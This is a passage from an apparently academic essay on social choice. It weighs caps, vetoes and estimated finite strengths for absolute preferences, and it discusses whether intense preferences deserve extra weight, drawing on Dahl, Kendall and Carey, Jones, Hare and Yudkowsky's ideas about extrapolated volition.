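A cap replaces each infinite rating with the lowest one allowed. With a minimum of 0, which a scale from 0 to 100 imposes automatically, the ratings match those in the earlier example of addition, and A beats C by 195 points to 190. Y then gets the one rule Y finds unacceptable, because X's dislike of the charge counts for more. If the minimum is anything below −5, C wins instead, so whoever sets the cap can decide the result. Neither cap can produce a cycle, because each option still has a single total. But if the group capped the gap between each pair of options separately, a cycle could return, as it did with the form whose highest answer was "10 points or more".

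Baum objects that a cap distorts the views of people with protected values. Z's capped ratings are 100 for the charge, 95 for the speed limit and 0 for no limit. On this scale, Z should accept up to a 5% risk of no limit to get the charge instead of the speed limit, but Z believes that no such risk is acceptable. The experiments only partly answer this objection. Many people like Z would probably accept some risk, but someone who accepts a risk of one in ten million may still reject a risk of one in twenty. A low cap can therefore misrepresent even people whose preferences have finite strength.

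Ranking absolute views above all others avoids having to decide how much ordinary preference would outweigh one. The group could count how many people's absolute views each option violates, choose the option with the fewest, and use ordinary ratings only to break ties. C violates nobody's, so it wins. Without C, A and B each violate one person's, and X's preference for A breaks the tie. This can't produce a cycle either, because the group orders the options by one number and breaks ties by another.

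Under the rule, ordinary benefits can't outweigh Y's refusal to give up the freedom to drive, but other people's absolute views can. If two people held Z's view, they would outvote Y two to one. The rule is worst for people like X, who have only ordinary preferences, because a single absolute view outweighs any number of those. X would therefore have a reason to claim an absolute objection to the charge. And if even a tiny risk of violating an absolute view counted as a violation, ordinary preferences would rarely matter.

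With vetoes, Y removes A and Z removes B. Only C is left, so the cycle disappears. This fully respects both views, as long as an acceptable option remains. If X vetoed the charge too, no option would remain, and the town would probably keep its existing rule. If it currently has no speed limit, Z's veto would then have no effect. Vetoes favour existing arrangements, much as Yudkowsky's rule makes it easier to block a change than to bring one about. They suit people who want to forbid an action better than people who think the group has a duty to act.

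A veto can also block what nearly everyone else wants. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Jonathan Baron asked people about practices such as cloning and genetic selection. Even when asked to suppose that allowing the practice had better consequences than banning it, and that almost everyone in a country wanted to allow it, people favoured a ban in 22% of cases.

The last option is to estimate a large but finite strength. Baron and Leshner suggest asking people about small amounts of harm and low probabilities, and extrapolating from their answers. Suppose Z, on reflection, would accept up to a 1 in 1,000 risk of B to get C instead of A. Z's rating of B is then −4,900, because 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−4,900) = 95. If Y would accept up to a 1 in 100 risk of A to get B instead of C, Y's rating of A is −900. The totals are −705 for A, −4,795 for B and 190 for C, so C wins, and A would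 win if C were unavailable.

These estimates restore the guarantee against cycles, but they make comparisons between people more important. If C is unavailable, A wins only because Z's gap of 4,995 points is much larger than Y's gap of 1,000. B would win if Z's points were worth less than about a fifth of the others'. Extrapolation could also go wrong if people accept a small risk only because they ignore it. Baron and Leshner don't know whether people would accept numbers calculated this way as a fair statement of their views.

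The experiments support using such estimates for people who accept small risks when they think about them. The way the group asks may also matter, since Baron found that people were more willing to make trade-offs when they imagined being the official responsible for the decision than when they imagined being a citizen answering a survey. If Z still rejects every risk after careful questioning, the group has no evidence for estimating a finite strength. It would have to choose between a cap, a veto and giving Z's view priority on ethical grounds.

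## Whether strongly held views should count for more

Even if a group could accurately measure and compare how strongly its members hold their preferences, it would still have to decide whether those who care more should have more say. Political scientists were arguing about this long before Yudkowsky suggested that a minority with strong preferences might counter a majority with weak ones.

### A majority that hardly minds

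Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, begin with two couples deciding after dinner whether to play bridge, go to the cinema, listen to chamber music or chat. Three of them don't much care. The fourth, Mr Smith, badly wants to chat, because he is too tired for bridge or the cinema and has listened to chamber music all afternoon. Kendall and Carey write that some theorists would find it easy to conclude that the group should chat, because this is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel.

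In *A Preface to Democratic Theory*, Robert Dahl (1956) had raised the same problem for whole countries. Majority rule counts everyone's preference equally, however strong it is. In a passage that Kendall and Carey quote, Dahl writes that even people who usually accept majority rule might find it intolerable when a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and a bare minority strongly prefers another.

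Dahl did not think a better rule would solve the problem. He expected anyone who tried to compare the strength of people's preferences across a population to end up in a "morass of obstacles to observation and comparison". According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on the book, he also rejected the usual American safeguards, such as giving every state the same number of senators. That arrangement gives extra weight to people in small states, whether or not they care more. Dahl thought that values shared by most citizens were the main protection for American minorities.

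In a 1960 textbook, Henry Mayo shares Dahl's unease. He asks whether it would defy common sense and fair play for a lukewarm majority of 50% plus one to overrule a passionate minority of 50% minus one, and answers that "in such artificial terms" it would. Kendall and Carey complain that neither man offers an ethical reason. Mayo adds only that such a split would hardly ever arise, except perhaps with permanent minorities, and Dahl turns to the value of stability.

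Kendall and Carey deny that strong preferences should win "just because they are intense". They are more concerned that a government will become unstable and lose people's cooperation if it ignores strong opposition. In their view, a good political system lets each side predict how strongly the other will react, which they call reciprocal anticipation. Anckar argues in *Intensitet och antecipation* (1992) that such anticipation works best in small, close groups. Families rarely vote, for example, because they know who minds most and usually talk until they agree. Members of a permanent committee often give way on questions they care little about and expect the others to do the same for them later.

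This is mainly a practical reason to take account of strength, and it favours people who can cause trouble. Kendall and Carey's own example is the American system before the Civil War, which they think "probably rates an A+" for reciprocal anticipation because each side could foresee the conflict. Senator John C. Calhoun, a leading defender of slavery, warned in 1850 that agitation over slavery would break up the Union. But the enslaved people, who had more at stake than anyone, could not vote, so a politician who tried only to predict which voters would react most strongly could have ignored them completely.

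### What people stand to lose

A fairer reason to count strength of preference is that it often shows how much a decision will affect someone's life. In 2010 the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argued that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. If a council plans to close a bus route, a woman who takes the bus to hospital three times a week should have more say than someone who uses it twice a year. She will probably care more, so a council that added up how strongly people felt would give her more say without investigating anyone's circumstances.

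A majority vote can also do more harm than good. In one of Anckar's examples, 60 people gain 10 points each from a policy and 40 people lose 20 points each. The policy wins the vote, although the losses come to 800 points and the gains to 600.

Counting strength can protect minorities too. Anckar describes a case from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, in which the same 60% of the population outvotes the same 40% on three questions in a row. On a fourth question, equality seems to require both that the larger group win again and that the smaller group get a turn. If the country added up strengths, the 40% would get their turn on any question they cared about more than 1.5 times as much as the 60% did. If they never cared that much more, they would still lose every time.

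Elections may already give strong preferences some extra weight. In Seth Hill's model in *Frustrated Majorities*, voters show how much they care through actions that take time or money, such as contacting politicians or donating to campaigns. Candidates then sometimes side with a minority that cares a lot, and Hill argues that this leaves voters better off by a utilitarian standard. Dahl likewise expected people with stronger preferences to be more active in politics. Anckar replies that people also differ in how much time, money and access they have, so a small donation from a poor voter may reflect a stronger preference than a large one from a rich voter.

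Even a perfect measure of how strongly people hold their preferences would sometimes be a poor measure of how much they have at stake. Anckar takes an example from the political theorist Peter Jones, in which a decision will affect two people equally. One understands this and has a strong preference, while the other doesn't know about the effects and has no clear view. If the group counts strength, the first person should get their way, but if it counts stakes, the two should have equal weight. Similarly, someone who has lived in a damp flat for twenty years may have stopped minding the damp, though repairs would help them as much as ever.

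### Equal votes and equal standing

One argument for ignoring strength of preference is that equal votes show that people have equal standing, since nobody has to prove that they care enough to deserve a full vote. This argument appeals to political equality, one of the three usual defenses of majority decisions in democracies according to *Five to Four* (2014), an article about voting on courts. The other two are that majority decisions are efficient and that they lead to the objectively best decision.

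This defence has a mathematical basis when there are two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is then the only rule that always gives a result (perhaps a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single voter who changes sides break a tie. But May's theorem, like Arrow's, covers only rules that ignore strength of preference. A rule that adds up strengths also treats voters alike in one sense, because if Ann and Ben swapped all their ratings, the totals would stay the same.

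Dahl's test for political equality is stricter. The result should not change if equal numbers of people from each side switch sides. Adding up strengths of preference can fail this test. Suppose two people support a plan at a strength of 1 each, and one person opposes it at a strength of 5. The plan loses by 5 points to 2. If the opponent and one supporter switch sides but care as much as before, the plan wins by 6 points to 1, although two people still support it and one still opposes it.

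A fixed budget of votes is a possible compromise. Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda*, write that a scheme with a single bonus vote, like the one that let minorities win in the earlier simulations, "treats everybody symmetrically but gives weight to intense preferences". Jones objects that such votes can't show who cares more overall. But for someone who values equal standing, it is an advantage that passionate people get the same budget as calm ones.

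### Fanatics and people who learn to care

The philosopher R. M. Hare described a Nazi so committed to killing Jews that he would want to die himself if he turned out to be Jewish. His preference is sincere, so it must count heavily if strength of preference is all that matters. Hare later accepted this, but doubted that any real fanatic could care enough to outweigh his victims' suffering.

A less extreme case shows why that reply may not be enough. Suppose 60 people in a town enjoy a religious festival and 40 hate it and want to ban it. Each of the 60 would lose 50 points from a ban, and each of the 40 would gain 90. The ban loses the vote by 60 to 40, but wins by 3,600 points to 3,000 if the town adds up strengths of preference. Counting strength, which is supposed to protect minorities that care a great deal, would here let a minority persecute a majority.

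Counting stakes would give a better result here. If the 40 live on the other side of town and never see the festival, it hardly affects their lives, so their hatred would count for little. But the town would then have to decide which effects are part of a person's stake. If the 40 lie awake thinking about the festival, a town that counts all distress would have to count theirs.

People can also make themselves care more. Usher (1987) writes in *Intensity of Preference Under Representative Government* that minorities may win by organising to act as though their preferences were intense. A perfect measure of strength would expose this pretence, but it would not help if the members spent a year attending rallies and reading only their own side's pamphlets, because by then they really would care more. Adding up strengths gives a group's members a reason to cultivate their grievances, and anyone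 who tries to stay calm loses influence.

Opponents of a group with strong views may come to feel more strongly too. Anckar, drawing on Kendall and Carey, notes that a minority that pushes hard can turn a majority's faint dislike into active opposition. Both sides might then care twice as much, which would make everyone angrier without changing the result.

### Strong wants and strong beliefs

In *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988), Jones argues that strength of feeling may matter when a group is choosing between people's wants, but not when it is trying to make a correct judgment. One friend's longing for noodles is relevant to the choice of a restaurant, but an engineer's strong feelings about whether a bridge is safe are not relevant to deciding whether it is. Many political disputes are more like the bridge case, because people disagree about whether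 a policy would work or whether it is right. Jones criticises pressure groups, vote trading and schemes with a fixed budget of votes for failing to separate intense wants from strong beliefs.

Wants and judgments can conflict within one person. Kendall and Carey imagine a man with his month's pay in his pocket who wants most of all to disappear and start a new life, but goes home to his family out of duty. They refuse to say that he "prefers" to go home. If a group measured only how strongly he wants things, it would help him leave, even though he thinks he ought to stay.

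A confident judgment deserves extra weight if the person who makes it is more reliable. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first. Five advisers, each right 60% of the time, choose the first answer, and one adviser, who is right 90% of the time, chooses the second. If they judge independently, the five advisers' agreement favours the first answer by about 7.6 to 1 (1.5⁵). The other adviser's opinion favours the second by 9 to 1, so the second answer is slightly more likely to be correct. But this calculation uses the advisers' records, not how sure they feel. We can check an engineer's past judgments by whether the bridges stood, but there is no agreed record of who has been right about ethics.

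Adler gives each of his impartial advisers equal weight because, on the theories he considers, their preferences together make one option morally better than another. He adds that if their preferences were only evidence of an independent moral fact, equal weights would be unjustified, because some advisers might have special expertise. Neither view gives an adviser more weight for having stronger preferences.

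One response is to use different rules for different questions. Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, contrasts adding up people's preferences with open discussion that aims at an agreed judgment. He suggests that a group that discusses its decisions may be able to choose its rule to suit the issue. The group could then add up strengths of preference to choose a restaurant, but use equal votes to decide whether capital punishment is wrong. Miller also thinks that discussion tends to produce preferences that fit along a single line, which would make cycles less likely.

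### Four kinds of strong ethical view

Ethical questions are harder to sort because most of them involve both wants and judgments. When people say that someone has a strong ethical view, they may mean that the person feels strongly, is confident of being right, thinks one option is much better than the other, or has a lot to lose. Suppose four people must decide whether their town should close its slaughterhouse:

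- Fay once saw a lorry full of pigs arriving and still cries when she thinks about it. She would close the slaughterhouse, but isn't sure she's right and doubts that closing it would do much good.
- Vera thinks there is a 60% chance that closing it is right. If it is, she thinks, it would prevent an enormous amount of suffering.
- Colin is 95% sure the town should keep it, because the animals would otherwise have a longer journey to another slaughterhouse. He thinks the difference is small.
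- Sam works there and would lose his job. He has expected this for years, so he is calm about it, and he thinks the ethical question is minor.

The table scores each person out of 10 in all four senses. For confidence, 0 means an even chance of being right and 10 means certainty.

| | Position | Feeling | Confidence | Judged difference | Personal stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | Close | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
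| Vera | Close | 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Colin | Keep | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Sam | Keep | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Result | | Close, 11 to 3 | Keep, 12 to 4 | Close, 11 to 3 | Keep, 10 to 2 |

If their votes counted equally, the four would tie. The slaughterhouse closes if the town weights votes by feeling or judged difference, and stays open if it weights them by confidence or personal stakes. Feeling and judged difference give the same result, but Fay's vote weighs most under one and Vera's under the other.

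Fay's distress matters because it is part of how the decision affects her, but it doesn't make her view more likely to be correct. Confidence matters because it affects how large a benefit someone should expect. It belongs to the second of three easily confused tasks that Baum and Slavkovik distinguish: weighing values against each other, allowing for uncertainty, and combining the views of different people. If Vera thinks there is a 60% chance that closing would be 9 points better and a 40% chance that it would be 1 point worse, she should expect closing to be better by 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5 points. If Colin thinks there is a 95% chance that keeping it open is 1 point better and a 5% chance that it is 1 point worse, he should expect a difference of only 0.9 points. On this measure, Vera's view is more than five times as strong as Colin's, even though she is less confident.

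The expected difference is the closest of these measures to what Baum needs for an ethical view, because it reflects how much better the person thinks one option is. But adding up expected differences would give more influence to anyone whose ethical theory makes the stakes enormous. If Colin adopted a theory on which keeping the slaughterhouse was a million times more important, his view would outweigh everybody else's, even if the theory was unlikely to be true.

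Sam has the best claim to extra weight if the group is combining people's interests, but none if it is combining their judgments about what is right. Adler's advisers, for instance, have to be impartial, so they would consider the loss of Sam's job in the same way whether or not they were Sam. Giving Sam's vote extra weight could also count his job twice, since Colin and Vera may already have allowed for it in their judgments. The animals have the most at stake but no votes, so a town that weights voters by their personal stakes would leave the animals out. Their suffering can affect the result only through views like Fay's and Vera's.

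Yudkowsky's phrase "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy" covers feeling and something close to confidence, but it doesn't clearly cover either of the other two meanings. His example of people who oppose cruelty to animals suggests that he wanted to give weight to other creatures' suffering, but a minority's emotions are an indirect measure of how much those creatures suffer.

### Whether Yudkowsky's safeguards are enough

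Yudkowsky wants the AI to use the wishes people would have after reflection, and he discounts muddled wishes, so some strong wishes people have now would not count. These safeguards meet some of the objections.

Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred's excuse is that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. The AI would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition, however strongly he wants it today.

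Reflection would have the same effect on any fanatics who would come to disown their hatred, and on people who worked themselves into a rage for tactical reasons and would later regret it. It would also help the person in Jones's example who has no clear view, because they would probably start to care once they learned how much the decision would affect them. And it would correct strong beliefs based on factual mistakes.

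Hare's Nazi might not change his mind, however. Adler describes a tradition, going back to David Hume, in which preferences are rational as long as they are consistent. Hume's example was someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched. The philosopher Michael Smith argues instead that fully rational people would all want the same things, because a rational desire needs a justification that other people could also accept. Adler thinks people can reasonably accept or reject this claim. He imagines a woman called Sarah who, setting aside her own position in society, wants much higher income taxes to make people's lives more equal, because equality fits the deepest values that she and her parents have always held. He sees nothing incoherent in her view, although someone from another family might reflect just as carefully and disagree.

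If Smith is right, people would agree after enough reflection, so there would be no cycles and no need to count strength of preference. If he is wrong, some people, perhaps including fanatics, will still disagree strongly after reflection, and the AI will still need a way to decide how much weight to give them. Reflection therefore can't justify counting strength, although it may reduce the harm when an AI does so.

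The discount for muddle is less useful against fanatics. It does apply to some stubborn people. Yudkowsky counts Fred's wish as muddled if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, and refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty. A consistent fanatic has no such contradiction, so the discount doesn't apply. It could even help the fanatic, because ordinary people often have mixed feelings. Suppose the 60 people who enjoy the festival also complain about the noise every year, so the AI counts their preference at half strength, and their total falls from 3,000 points to 1,500. If the AI then doubles that total because they are objecting to a change, it returns to 3,000, and the 40 who want a ban still win with 3,600.

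Neither safeguard resolves the objection about equal standing. Among people whose wishes are equally consistent and well informed, those with mild wishes would still have less say than those with strong ones. The AI could give everyone the same total influence, as in Yudkowsky's later idea of an auction, but that would be a separate rule.

Reflecting together could also give passionate people more influence. *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, an essay against political deliberation, warns that people with "intense preferences and abundant resources" can easily hijack institutions designed to encourage discussion. Yudkowsky wants the AI to model people as they grow and talk together, although it could ignore social influences they would not want included. An AI could leave out differences in wealth fairly easily, but it would be harder to decide how far to let one person's passion persuade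 another, because some passionate people are right.

A human committee can't predict what its members would want after years of reflection, and Yudkowsky warns against trying. He thinks people are too unreliable at such predictions and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred tells a friend "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," the friend should accept that. X, Y and Z could give each other information and time to think before rating their options, but they would then have to accept the results, including any ratings that came from hatred.
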